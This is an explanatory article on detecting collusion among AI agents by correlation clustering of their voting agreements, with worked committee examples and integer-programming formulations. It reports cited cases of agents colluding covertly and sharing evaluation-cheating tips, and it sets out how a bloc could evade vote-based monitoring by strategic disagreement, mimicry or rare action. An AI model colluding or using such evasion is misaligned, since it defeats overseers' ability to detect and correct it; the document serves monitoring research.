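# Detecting colluding AI agents by correlation clustering of their agreements and disagreements

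## Colluding agents and what their agreements might reveal

Correlation clustering sorts the members of a set into groups using only which pairs agree and which disagree. The best grouping has the fewest pairs that either disagree within a group or agree across groups. Aref and Neal (2021) used it in *Identifying hidden coalitions in the US House of Representatives* to look for coalitions among American legislators. The same calculation works on the votes, reviews or answers of AI systems, where unusually high agreement might expose systems that are secretly working together.

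### Agents, committees and collusion

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" in the broad textbook sense, to mean anything autonomous that perceives an environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Here the term has a narrower meaning, an AI system, usually a language model with instructions and tools, that makes recorded decisions alongside other agents. Several agents that interact make up a multi-agent system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites groups of agents that were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders.

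Suppose a foundation asks a committee of six AI agents, A to F, to review grant applications. The agents discuss each application in a conversation that the foundation's staff can read, then vote yes or no. The foundation funds a project if at least four agents vote yes. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) used a similar arrangement to study collusion in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* They had committees of three to eight agents talk in public for four rounds and then vote between two options, on matters such as hiring, auditing and research funding.

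The closest match outside the laboratory is the decentralised autonomous organisation, an online body whose members govern it by voting on proposals. Several are experimenting with AI delegates, according to *DAO-AI* (2025). The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a trial in which agents voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight such organisations, so that researchers could compare the agents' votes with the human results.

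Collusion is cooperation among some agents towards an end that the people running the system did not approve. For example, A, B and C would be colluding if they had arranged to back every application from one university, regardless of merit. The set of agents that are actually colluding is called a bloc, which here would be A, B and C.

Definitions of collusion differ. In economics and law the word usually implies secrecy and a victim, such as the customers of firms that fix prices. Hammond and colleagues drop both conditions and call any unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion, partly because it is hard to ascribe an intent to collude to a simple trading program. Nakamura and colleagues require a subset of agents to coordinate to steer the system away from its intended objective. Agents have cooperated like this without being asked. In 2026 OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as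 a message board for tips on cheating in evaluation tasks, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). The investigators' working definition, which Murtuza quotes in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), also depended on whether the developers had intended the cooperation.

All of these definitions require some kind of cooperation. Two agents that reach the same verdict independently, whether on the merits or because they share a bias, are not colluding, however often they agree. A record of votes looks the same whether agents collude or agree independently, and this causes most of the difficulty with the method.

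### Why an overseer might look at decisions

Reading the conversation may not reveal a bloc, because a colluding committee member need not write anything false or even odd. One agent might praise an application's methods and another find the budget reasonable, as honest reviewers often do. Mohsin and Rahman observe that every message can look fine while the overall pattern reveals the collusion. In 57% of the attempts they studied, no colluder argued in public for the bloc's preferred option before the vote. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one environment in which the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

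Language models can also hide messages inside ordinary text, a practice called steganography, but colluding agents may not need it. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents could recognise willing partners through clues in normal public discussion, and that monitors with access to the full conversation often missed this. Making monitors more suspicious is not an easy remedy, since they may then routinely flag legitimate collaboration.

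The overseer often has no conversation to read. The agents may belong to different companies or talk over a channel the overseer cannot see, or the operator may have kept only the results. The overseer then has only a list of who decided what. In decentralised organisations, that list is public, along with the text of each proposal and the time of each vote.

Decisions are also useful to monitor because a committee does harm through them. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned in text to collude but then often chose non-collusive actions, and in such a case a record of votes would correctly show little collusion. They also conclude that neither conversations nor actions alone capture every kind of collusion, so an overseer who has only the votes may miss some of it.

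### From votes to groups

Here is an invented record for the foundation's committee, with eight applications and a yes (Y) or no (N) from each agent.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N |
| B | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | N |
| C | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N |
| D | N | Y | Y | N | N | N | Y | Y |
| E | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | Y |
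| F | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | N | N | Y |

Six agents make fifteen pairs. Counting the applications on which each pair voted the same way gives the pairwise agreement data:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | | | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | | | | 6 | 3 |
| E | | | | | 3 |

Two agents that voted by tossing fair coins would agree on four applications out of eight on average. A simple rule is to mark a pair plus if it agreed more than four times, minus if it agreed fewer than four times, and leave it unmarked if it agreed exactly four times. The result is a signed graph, in which each marked pair of agents is joined by an edge whose sign is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. This committee has four positive edges (A–B, A–C, B–C and D–E) and eleven negative ones.

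A partition divides the agents into groups, with each agent in exactly one. A group is any part of a partition that an algorithm returns, whatever the reason its members belong together, and it can have a single member. The partition {A, B, C}, {D, E}, {F} fits these votes perfectly because every positive edge lies inside a group and every negative edge runs between two groups. This property is called k-balance, and here k is 3. Real records seldom fit a partition perfectly, so correlation clustering looks for the partition with the fewest positive edges between groups and negative edges inside them, counted together.

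This clean result depends on the rule for marking edges. Suppose the overseer marks a pair plus only if they agree at least seven times, and minus otherwise. With the same votes, D and E no longer belong together. A still has positive edges to B and C, but the edge between B and C is now negative, so no partition can satisfy all three edges. The overseer can keep A, B and C together, split off B, or split off C. Each choice violates exactly one edge, so the three partitions are equally good.

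Signed graphs of AI output already exist for other purposes. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (2026), for instance, marks which of several agents' responses support or contradict one another, to combine them into one final answer. Finding a bloc takes more than finding a group, because agents can be grouped together without colluding. The rule that put A, B and C together also put D and E together, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether either set is colluding. A, B and C may just dislike expensive projects. Aref and Neal, who call their groups of legislators "coalitions", caution that membership of one does not necessarily imply cohesion with its other members.

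An overseer who treats a group as a bloc risks a false positive, a report of collusion against agents that are not colluding. (This "positive" is unrelated to positive edges.) In statistics this is a type-I error, which Rose and colleagues define as the probability that a test rejects the hypothesis of no collusion when that hypothesis is true. Innocent agents can look like colluders in many ways. The innocent cases in Mohsin and Rahman's tests include agents that coordinate honestly in private, agents that receive an instruction to collude and refuse it, and groups under open pressure from costs to pick a particular option.

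False positives matter more when collusion is rare. Suppose one committee in a hundred contains a bloc, and a method catches every bloc but also flags 5% of honest committees. Among 10,000 committees, it would raise 100 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about five in six alarms would be false.

### The inference in six premises

To get from a table of votes to the conclusion that A, B and C are colluding, an overseer has to accept six premises.

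1. A bloc appears as a cohesive group in the signed graph. Its members have to agree with one another more than with outsiders, and over enough of the record for it to show. Suppose A and D had colluded on application 7 alone. It passed with exactly four yes votes, two of them theirs, so the collusion would have decided the outcome. A and D would still have a negative edge and sit in different groups.

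2. An algorithm can compute the best partition, and that partition settles something definite about each agent. There are 203 ways to divide even six agents, and the number climbs steeply as agents join. Ties are a separate trouble. Aref and Neal note that several optimal partitions may exist, and under the stricter rule above B shares a group with A in two of the three best partitions and sits alone in the third. An overseer who saw only one of them would not know that B's place was open.

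3. The record of behaviour yields the right signs. Somebody has to choose what counts as agreement and how much of it earns a plus. If most applications were plainly good or plainly bad, honest agents would agree on nearly all of them, and the "more than half" rule would put the whole committee into one group.

4. The agreement comes from collusion and not from another cause. A, B and C may be copies of one model, with the same training and the same blind spots. Hammond and colleagues point out that the decisions of AI agents can become correlated through a common cause or process as well as through explicit communication.

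5. The result survives random error. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and eight votes are not many. A pair of coin-tossers has a 37 in 256 chance of agreeing at least six times out of eight, so a committee of six coin-tossers would produce about two such pairs on average. The six agreements between D and E are no more remarkable than that.

6. The result survives agents that choose their behaviour to mislead. A bloc whose members know how the overseer counts can vote against one another on applications they do not care about. They can also copy an honest agent's votes until the algorithm places that agent in their group.

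A method can fail at any of these six premises, and strength at one does not make up for weakness at another. If each premise held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 53% of the time. The overseer misses a bloc when the first premise fails and accuses honest agents when the fourth fails. Deliberate deception can cause either error. A proof that no other partition fits the signs better is relevant only to the second premise, and it does not rule out another partition that fits equally well.

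## Signed graphs, balance and k-balance

The first premise, that a bloc appears as a group, depends on what k-balance requires. The idea of balance began in psychology, to explain which combinations of liking and disliking people find comfortable.

### From attitudes to graphs

In 1946 the psychologist Fritz Heider described how a person's attitudes to another person and to a third thing fit together. If Ann likes Bob and Bob dislikes a film, Ann is comfortable disliking the film too. If Ann likes the film, the three attitudes clash. Heider called the comfortable combinations balanced. He expected a person with an unbalanced combination to change an attitude, or to feel tension if they could not.

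Ten years later, Cartwright and Harary (1956) expressed this idea mathematically in *Structural Balance*. They drew people as points and relations as edges, each marked plus or minus, so that one definition could cover a group of any size. They also distinguished disliking someone, which is a negative edge, from having no relation with them, which is no edge. To show why this distinction mattered, they reanalysed an experiment in which Jordan had asked people to rate the unpleasantness of 64 imaginary situations. Jordan had counted "no sort of bond" as a negative relation, and his average ratings were 46 for balanced situations and 57 for unbalanced ones. When Cartwright and Harary treated "no sort of bond" as a missing edge and excluded the situations that no longer formed a cycle, the averages were 39 and 66.

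The equivalent for an overseer is a pair of agents that never reviewed the same application. Marking that pair minus would treat missing data as disagreement.

Three agents with an edge between every two of them can form only four kinds of triangle.

| Signs of the three edges | Negative edges | Fits one or two groups? | Fits any number of groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0 | Yes | Yes, one group |
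| + − − | 2 | Yes | Yes, two groups |
| + + − | 1 | No | No |
| − − − | 3 | No | Yes, three groups |

A triangle with two positive edges and one negative edge cannot be balanced with any number of groups, because the positive edges force all three agents into one group, which then contains the negative edge. A triangle with three negative edges can be balanced with three groups but not with two, because each agent must be in its own group.

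Cartwright and Harary, following Heider, counted the all-negative triangle as unbalanced. Doreian (2017) recounts in *Reflections on Studying Signed Networks* that the sociologist James Davis proposed in 1967 counting it as balanced, because some human groups split into more than two hostile camps. Doreian and Mrvar date the name "k-balance" to 1996 in *Structural Balance and Signed International Relations*. They use it for both versions, with k = 2 for Cartwright and Harary's and k > 2 for Davis's.

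### The two cycle conditions

Two-group balance is k-balance with k limited to one or two. Each property has an equivalent test that uses only cycles. A cycle is a route along edges that returns to its starting agent without visiting any other agent twice.

- Two-group balance holds exactly when every cycle has an even number of negative edges. One cycle with an odd number is enough to rule it out.
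- k-balance holds for some k exactly when no cycle has exactly one negative edge.

This is because, in a graph that fits two groups perfectly, each negative edge in a cycle leads to the other group and each positive edge stays in the same one. A cycle ends where it began, so it must have an even number of negative edges. With three groups, a cycle can have three negative edges, going from the first group to the second, then to the third and back to the first. It can never have exactly one, because a cycle that leaves a group needs another negative edge to return.

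The proof in the other direction also constructs the groups. Traag, Doreian and Mrvar (2018), in *Partitioning signed networks*, put two agents in the same group whenever a chain of positive edges connects them, so no positive edge runs between groups. A negative edge between two agents in the same group would form a cycle with the chain of positive edges connecting them. That cycle would have exactly one negative edge, which the condition forbids. Every negative edge therefore runs between groups, as k-balance requires. Traag and colleagues credit Davis with this theorem for complete graphs, where every pair has an edge, and Cartwright and Harary with the extension to other graphs. Gottstein, Parsaei-Majd and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Weakly Negative Circles Versus Best Clustering in Signed Graphs*, credit Davis with the general result.

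In a complete graph, checking the triangles is enough to test for balance and k-balance. The foundation's committee of six has 20 of them. One is all positive (A, B and C), 13 have two negative edges, and six are all negative. None has exactly one negative edge, so the graph is k-balanced. The six all-negative triangles rule out two-group balance.

A single yes-or-no vote can't produce an all-negative triangle, because at least two of any three agents must vote the same way. The agreements from one vote therefore always fit two groups. All-negative triangles can appear when many votes are added up. A, D and F never voted unanimously on the eight applications, so exactly two of them agreed each time, but the pair varied. A and D agreed three times, A and F twice, and D and F three times. Every pair agreed on fewer than half of the applications, so all three edges are negative.

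A complete k-balanced graph has only one perfect partition, because the sign of the edge between any two agents determines whether they belong together. When some edges are missing, there may be several perfect partitions. For example, two groups with no edges between them can merge without putting a negative edge inside a group.

### Frustrated edges and the clusterability indices

Few real graphs are k-balanced. Gallo, Garlaschelli and Squartini (2024), in *Assessing frustration in real-world signed networks*, examined 17 networks, including parliaments, schools and alliances between countries, and none was k-balanced. In a network of the US Senate with 2,461 edges, the best partition they found left 247 misplaced. Since a single misplaced edge means a graph is not k-balanced, it is more useful to measure how far the graph is from k-balance.

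The usual name for a misplaced edge is a frustrated edge. For a partition P, the number of frustrated edges is

F(P) = negative edges inside groups + positive edges between groups.

The term "frustration" comes from the physics of magnets. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three atomic magnets, each of which can point up or down and tends to point the opposite way to its neighbours. Two of them can point opposite ways, but the third must then match one of them. The same problem arises when an all-negative triangle has to be divided into two groups.

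Aref and Neal define two indices for a signed graph G with n agents. The k-clusterability index, C_k(G), is the smallest F(P) over all partitions into k groups. The clusterability index, C(G), is the smallest F(P) over partitions into any number of groups from 1 to n. The smallest optimal number of groups is the lowest k for which C_k(G) equals C(G). These indices are hard to compute for large graphs.

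Their example has five nodes. Its two positive edges lie among nodes 1, 2 and 3. Of its five negative edges, one joins 4 and 5, and the other four connect 4 or 5 to the first three nodes. The best division into two groups is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, which leaves the edge between 4 and 5 frustrated, so C_2(G) = 1. Putting 4 and 5 in separate groups leaves no edge frustrated, so C_3(G) = C(G) = 0, and the smallest optimal number of groups is three.

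For the foundation's six agents, C_k(G) runs 11, 2, 0, 1, 3, 4 as k goes from 1 to 6. With one group, all eleven negative edges are frustrated. With two, the best choice is to put F with D and E, at a cost of two. Three groups fit perfectly. Beyond three, every further split has to separate agents that agree. (These figures require each group to have at least one member. If groups may be empty, the index stays at 0 from k = 3 onwards.)

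The index can differ from the number of cycles that break the rule. Gottstein and colleagues describe a complete graph of four nodes in which two edges with no node in common are negative and the other four are positive. Each of the four triangles has exactly one negative edge and so breaks the rule, but C(G) is 2, because removing the two negative edges repairs them all. The index can also differ from the largest number of offending triangles that share no edge, which is 1 here because any two triangles have an edge in common.

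Groups in a signed graph also differ from communities in an unsigned graph, which are sets of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest. For example, two teams of five agents might have a positive edge between every two members of a team, one positive edge linking the teams and no other edges. A community-detection method would normally separate the teams. Correlation clustering puts all ten agents in one group, because separating the teams would frustrate the edge between them. It needs negative edges to tell groups apart and does not take edge density into account.

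Doreian reports that a method based on modularity, a common measure of community structure, divided a network of countries into far too many groups because it handled negative edges badly. On the same network, an algorithm based on balance produced unreasonably large groups.

The theorems hold for any set of signs, whatever produced them, so they don't require Heider's psychology to be right. The evidence for that psychology is mixed. Doreian reports that in a well-known record of relations within a group of people, two of the four balanced patterns among three people became rarer over time and two of the four unbalanced ones became more common. Vaccario and colleagues find the evidence strongest for small triangles and weakest for whole networks. A low index is also not evidence of any particular process, and *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (2024) found balance emerging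 from ordinary interactions between language models.

### The same bloc in three committees

Suppose the foundation now has seven agents, of which A to D are honest and E, F and G are colluding. The overseer marks pairs by the same "more than half" rule as before. The resulting graph depends as much on the honest agents as on the colluding ones.

If A, B, C and D judge applications in much the same way and usually differ from the bloc of E, F and G, every pair within each set is positive and the twelve edges between the sets are negative. The partition is {A, B, C, D} and {E, F, G}, with no frustrated edges. The first premise holds here, since the bloc is exactly one of the groups. But the graph doesn't show which one. The votes could have been identical if A, B, C and D had been colluding against three honest reviewers, if both groups had been colluding, or if neither had. Picking the smaller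 group would correctly identify the colluders in this committee, but it would fail wherever colluders are in the majority.

Honest agents that disagree with one another produce a different graph. Suppose E, F and G vote together on all ten applications, and there are four honest agents. A single honest agent votes with the bloc on four of the applications, a different one each time, and two honest agents vote with it on the other six, a different pair each time. Each honest agent then agrees with every other agent, honest or colluding, on exactly four of the ten applications. The only positive edges are the three inside the bloc, and the perfect partition puts E, F and G in one group and each honest agent in a group of its own.

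This is the most favourable case for the overseer, because collusion takes at least two agents and only one group has that many. But the bloc stands out only because the honest reviewers agree so little. Agents deciding by coin toss would agree on five applications out of ten on average, and reviewers that agreed less often than that would be of little use to a foundation. If a plus required more agreement, more sensible reviewers could produce the same graph, but E, F and G might then be three honest agents with similar tastes.

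A bloc that rarely acts may not show up in the graph. Suppose the seven agents vote unanimously on 95 of 100 applications. The other five applications come from one university, and E, F and G back them regardless of merit. Each of the five also wins the sincere support of one honest agent. A supports two of them, and B, C and D support one each. Funding takes four votes, so all five pass by four to three. The bloc's members agreed with each other all 100 times, and every other pair agreed between 96 and 98 times. All 21 edges are positive and the only group is the whole committee, even though the bloc decided five grants.

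C(G) is 0 in all three committees, but the smallest optimal number of groups is two, five and one respectively. A perfect fit therefore does not assure the overseer that a bloc has a group to itself. A bloc gets its own group only if its members' agreement reaches the overseer's threshold with one another and falls below it with everyone else. A bloc can avoid being separated in this way by having little to collude about.

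### Agents in two blocs and looser models

A partition puts each agent in exactly one group, but an agent can collude with more than one set of partners. Suppose G colludes with E and F over one university's applications and with C and D over another's. C and D usually agree with each other, as do E and F, but each pair usually disagrees with the other. G has positive edges to all four.

C, E and G now form a triangle with exactly one negative edge, so the graph isn't k-balanced. The two best partitions group G either with C and D or with E and F. Each leaves two frustrated edges and omits half of G's collusion.

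Doreian and Mrvar proposed relaxed balance in 2009 to describe patterns like this, because human groups contain popular people, whom members of several camps like, and perhaps mediators. It allows the edges between two groups to be mostly positive, or the edges inside a group to be mostly negative, and counts as errors only the edges that go against the prevailing sign. Doreian mentions one group whose members all disliked each other, a "den of vipers". Under relaxed balance, G can form a group alone, with positive edges to {C, D} and {E, F}, without any errors. An honest agent that often saw merit on both sides would produce the same signs.

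With this freedom, every signed graph fits perfectly if each agent has its own group, as Gallo and colleagues point out. At most one edge then joins any two groups, and a single edge cannot contradict its own sign. Such a fit is uninformative, so analysts limit the number of groups, as *Signed Graph Analysis for the Interpretation of Voting Behavior* (2017) does.

Another approach drops the requirement that every agent belong to a group. Aronsson and Chehreghani (2025), in *An Efficient Local Search Approach for Polarized Community Discovery in Signed Networks*, look for k opposed communities and leave the remaining members in a neutral set. Their example is a heated political debate on a social network, in which many users take no part. Their method looks for the communities with the highest score on

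(positive − negative edges inside communities) + α × (negative − positive edges between communities) − β × (sum of the squared community sizes).

The number α sets how much opposition between communities counts, and β penalises large or uneven communities. Edges to neutral members do not count.

Aronsson and Chehreghani set α to 1 when there are two communities. For the five agents here, the natural communities are {C, D} and {E, F}. Adding G to either one would put two positive edges inside that community and two between the communities, and these would cancel out in the score. The size penalty would still rise, so for any small positive β the best score leaves G in the neutral set with the bystanders, even though G is the one agent of the five that colludes with all the others.

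## Finding the best partition exactly

The second premise was that an algorithm can compute the best partition. For a committee of ten agents or fewer, a computer can try every partition. Larger committees need integer programming. It has found provably best partitions of graphs with several hundred members, but it can struggle with graphs of fifty or sixty.

### The objective, with and without weights

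Correlation clustering means finding the partition P with the smallest F(P), the number of frustrated edges, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Bansal, Blum and Chawla named the problem in *Correlation Clustering* (2004), but Arınık, Figueiredo and Labatut point out in *Efficient Enumeration of the Optimal Solutions to the Correlation Clustering problem* (2023) that researchers had worked on it earlier. Computer scientists call the problem cluster editing when every pair of agents has a sign and all edges count equally, and usually call it clique partitioning when every pair has a weight. Results about either one carry over to correlation clustering.

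Counting every frustrated edge as one treats a pair that barely disagreed like a pair that never agreed. The weighted version gives each edge a size as well as a sign, and minimises

total weight of negative edges inside groups + total weight of positive edges between groups.

One natural weight for a pair of agents is the number of times they agree minus the number of times they disagree. *Troika algorithm* (Aref and Ng, 2025) describes benchmark graphs that researchers built this way from tables of objects and their attributes. A table of agents and their votes has the same form.

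Weights can break ties between partitions that signs alone cannot. Suppose A, B and C vote on ten applications. A and B agree on seven, A and C on six, and B and C on three. The signs are plus, plus and minus, so three partitions tie at one frustrated edge each. The weights are +4, +2 and −4. Separating C from the other two frustrates an edge of absolute weight 2, while separating B, or keeping all three together, frustrates one of absolute weight 4. The best weighted partition is therefore {A, B} and {C}, with no ties.

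The objective can also be turned round. If every agent is alone, every positive edge is frustrated. Bringing a positive edge inside a group then removes one frustrated edge, and bringing a negative edge inside adds one. So

F(P) = all positive edges − (positive edges inside groups − negative edges inside groups).

The number of positive edges is fixed, so the partition with the fewest frustrated edges also has the largest surplus of positive over negative edges inside its groups. Work on clique partitioning usually states the problem as maximising this surplus.

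### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Böcker, Briesemeister and Klau (2011) credit Křivánek and Morávek with proving in 1986 that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every signed graph, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of agents, would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one. Kellerhals, Koana and colleagues (2021), in *The PACE 2021 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge*, report the stronger result that, under the exponential time hypothesis (a common assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are), the running time on the hardest graphs must grow exponentially with the number of agents.

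These results describe how the work grows in the worst cases, so some large graphs are still easy to partition. If a graph is k-balanced, for example, following the chains of positive edges gives a perfect partition almost at once, however many agents there are. Small graphs are also easy because they have few partitions to check.

The number of partitions of n agents is called the nth Bell number. To count the partitions of seven agents, pick one of them, G, and consider how many of the other six are outside G's group. If j of them are outside, there are a certain number of ways to choose those j, and they can then form groups among themselves in as many ways as there are partitions of j agents. Adding up the cases from j = 0 to j = 6 gives

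1 + 6 + 30 + 100 + 225 + 312 + 203 = 877.

The last column of this table assumes a computer that checks a million partitions a second.

| Agents | Partitions | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 877 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 115,975 | about a tenth of a second |
| 15 | 1,382,958,545 | 23 minutes |
| 20 | 51,724,158,235,372 | about 20 months |

The committees in Mohsin and Rahman's collusion tests had at most eight agents, and so at most 4,140 partitions. An overseer can check them all without special software, and doing so also reveals any ties for the best partition.

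### A committee of seven, worked in full

Suppose seven agents fall into two camps, one with A, B, C and D and the other with E, F and G. Two agents agree if they are in the same camp and disagree otherwise, except that A and B disagree, and D and E agree.

| | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| B | | + | + | − | − | − |
| C | | | + | − | − | − |
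| D | | | | + | − | − |
| E | | | | | + | + |
| F | | | | | | + |

There are nine positive edges and twelve negative ones. The obvious partition follows the two camps. Here it is beside three alternatives.

| Partition | Negative edges inside groups | Positive edges between groups | Frustrated edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C, D}, {E, F, G} | A–B | D–E | 2 |
| {A, B, C}, {D, E, F, G} | A–B, D–F, D–G | A–D, B–D, C–D | 6 |
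| Seven groups of one | none | all nine | 9 |
| One group of seven | all twelve | none | 12 |

Moving D into E's group satisfies the edge between them, but it separates D from A, B and C, with which it agrees, and puts it with F and G, with which it disagrees.

The partition into camps is the best of the four compared, and two triangles prove that none of the 877 partitions is better. A, B and C form a triangle with exactly one negative edge, A–B, so every partition frustrates at least one of its three edges. The same is true of the triangle formed by D, E and F, whose only negative edge is D–F. The triangles share no edge, so every partition frustrates at least two edges, and the partition into camps frustrates exactly two.

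No other partition can tie with it either. The edge D–E forms a triangle with each of the other five agents, and each of these triangles has exactly one negative edge. If D–E were not frustrated, each triangle would need a frustrated edge of its own, making at least five. So any partition with only two frustrated edges must frustrate D–E. The other frustrated edge must belong to both triangle A, B, C and triangle A, B, D, which share only the edge A–B. Every pair of agents in this committee has an edge, so the frustrated edges determine who is grouped with whom.

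The same argument gives a lower bound for any signed graph. *Correlation Clustering for General Graphs* (Parsaei-Majd, 2025) states it for cycles of any length: the minimum number of frustrated edges is at least the largest number of cycles that each have exactly one negative edge and share no edges with one another. The bound can be lower than the true minimum. For Gottstein and colleagues' four-node graph, the bound is 1 and the true minimum is 2.

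The bound is often close to the true minimum in practice. Froese, Kellerhals and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterizing Cluster Editing by the Number of Deletions*, solved 109 of 189 benchmark graphs within five minutes each, the largest with 347 nodes. They also searched each graph for as many edge-disjoint triangles of this kind as they could find. In 54 of the solved graphs, the number of triangles equalled the smallest number of frustrated edges, so the triangles were enough to prove that no partition could do better. The median shortfall was one edge, on graphs where the median minimum was 322. The bound may be weaker on the 80 unsolved graphs.

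### Two linear programs

When a graph is too large to check every partition, an overseer can write the task as a binary linear program, which has unknowns that can each be 0 or 1, a total to minimise, and constraints. Neither the total nor the constraints can multiply unknowns together. General-purpose software called a solver then finds the best values for the unknowns. Aref and Neal use two such programs, one with a limit on the number of groups and one without.

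The program with a limit, which can be called the membership program, has an unknown x_ic for each agent i and each group c. It equals 1 if agent i belongs to group c and 0 if not. There is also an unknown f_ij for each edge, which equals 1 if the edge between i and j is frustrated. The program minimises the sum of all the f_ij, subject to these constraints:

- For each agent i, the sum of x_ic over all k groups equals 1.
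- For each positive edge and each group c, f_ij ≥ x_ic − x_jc.
- For each negative edge and each group c, f_ij ≥ x_ic + x_jc − 1.

The constraint on each agent puts it in exactly one group. The constraints on positive edges force f_ij to 1 whenever the two agents are in different groups. If D is in group 1 and E is in group 2, the right-hand side for group 1 is 1 − 0 = 1, so D–E counts as frustrated. If they were in the same group, the right-hand side would be 0 for every group. The constraints on negative edges force f_ij to 1 whenever the two agents are in the same group. If A and B are both in group 1, the right-hand side for that group is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so A–B counts as frustrated. If they are in different groups, the right-hand side is never more than 0. The constraints allow f_ij to be 1 even when the edge is satisfied, but that would only add to the total, so no best solution includes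 it.

These constraints allow empty groups, although Aref and Neal define a partition into k groups as having none. The program therefore finds the best partition into at most k groups. To require exactly k, the overseer can add a constraint for each group c that the sum of x_ic over all agents is at least 1. The added constraints change the result when the best partition has fewer than k groups, because the solver then has to split a group that would be better left whole.

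The program without a limit, which can be called the pair program, has one unknown, y_ij, for each pair of agents and none for groups. y_ij equals 1 if agents i and j are in the same group and 0 if they are in different groups. A positive edge adds 1 − y_ij to the total and a negative edge adds y_ij, so the total is again the number of frustrated edges. Grötschel and Wakabayashi devised this form in 1989 for graphs in which every pair has an edge, and Aref and Neal adapted it to graphs with missing edges.

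Without constraints, the solver would set y_ij to 1 for every positive edge and 0 for every negative edge, and the total would be 0. In the committee of seven, that would put A with C and C with B, but keep A and B apart, which is not a partition. The triangle constraints rule this out. For any three agents i, j and k,

y_ij + y_jk ≤ 1 + y_ik.

If i is grouped with j and j with k, the left-hand side is 2, so y_ik must be 1 and i is grouped with k as well. Each set of three agents needs three such constraints, one for each agent that could be in the middle. When all the constraints hold, the pairs that are together form proper groups. The solver also chooses the number of groups.

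The sizes of the two programs grow at different rates. With n agents, m edges and k groups, they are:

| | Membership program | Pair program |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | nk + m | n(n − 1)/2 |
| Constraints | mk + n | up to n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 |
| Committee of seven, k = 2 | 35 unknowns, 49 constraints | 21 unknowns, 105 constraints |
| 448 legislators with 31,936 edges, k = 7 | 35,072 unknowns, 224,000 constraints | 100,128 unknowns, 27,403,185 constraints |

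If k stays fixed, the membership program has a few constraints for each edge, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the constraints. The pair program has three constraints for each set of three agents, so doubling the number of agents multiplies them by about eight. The membership program keeps this advantage only while k is small. Covering every partition requires k to be as large as n, and the number of constraints then also grows with the cube of n.

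This is why Aref and Neal use both programs. The pair program finds the smallest number of frustrated edges over all partitions. The membership program, run with k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, finds the fewest groups that reach that number. The membership program alone could not rule out an improvement at some larger k.

Many of the triangle constraints are unnecessary. Grötschel and Wakabayashi noticed this in their experiments, according to *Subnetwork Constraints for Tighter Upper Bounds and Exact Solution* (2021). Sukegawa (2026), in *On the redundancy of transitivity constraints in the clique partitioning problem*, proves that the constraint above can be dropped whenever the weights of the edges i–j and j–k add up to less than zero. Putting agents together across a negative edge makes the partition worse, so the best partition does this only when a positive edge makes up for it. When all weights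 are +1 or −1, lowering every weight by a tiny amount makes a plus and a minus add up to less than zero, and the best partition for the lowered weights is still a best partition for the original ones. This leaves only the constraints with two positive edges on the left, which are 16 of the 105 in the committee of seven.

### How a solver proves its answer

A solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the smallest possible number of frustrated edges. The upper bound is the number of frustrated edges in the best partition found so far, called the incumbent. The lower bound is a number that no partition can go below. The solver lowers the upper bound and raises the lower bound, and when the two are equal, it has proved that the incumbent is optimal.

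The lower bound comes from relaxing the program, which means letting the unknowns take any value between 0 and 1. This is much easier to solve. Every true partition is still allowed, so the best relaxed total can't be higher than the best real one. In the pair program, the relaxed total already contains the argument from triangles. For A, B and C, the edges contribute

(1 − y_AC) + (1 − y_BC) + y_AB,

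and the constraint y_AC + y_BC ≤ 1 + y_AB makes this at least 1, even for fractions. The triangle D, E, F contributes at least 1 in the same way. The lower bound for the committee of seven is therefore 2 from the start, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds the partition into camps. The relaxation can also do better than counting separate triangles. In Gottstein and colleagues' graph, it combines all four overlapping triangles and gives a lower bound of 2, which is the true answer.

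The membership program starts from a weaker lower bound. When k is at least 2, assigning 1/k of every agent to each group satisfies all the constraints with every f_ij at 0, so the relaxed total is 0 for any graph. The solver has to do more work to raise this bound, so having fewer constraints does not guarantee a shorter run.

If the bounds don't meet at the start, the solver splits the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. Suppose agent V agrees with W, X, Y and Z, but those four all disagree with one another. Putting V with any one of them leaves three frustrated edges, so the upper bound is 3. In the relaxed pair program, V can be half together with each of the four, at a cost of one half for each edge, so the lower bound is only 2. The solver might then consider two cases:

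- V and W are together. Each of X, Y and Z agrees with V and disagrees with W, so wherever it goes, one of those two edges is frustrated. The total is at least 3.
- V and W are apart. Their edge is frustrated, which costs 1. The relaxed cost of the rest is 1.5, giving 2.5. A number of edges has to be whole, so the total is at least 3.

Neither case can beat the solver's current 3, so 3 is optimal. On a larger graph, the solver splits cases into further cases and drops any case once its lower bound reaches the best value found so far. Most solvers also add constraints that every true partition satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. This combination is called branch and cut.

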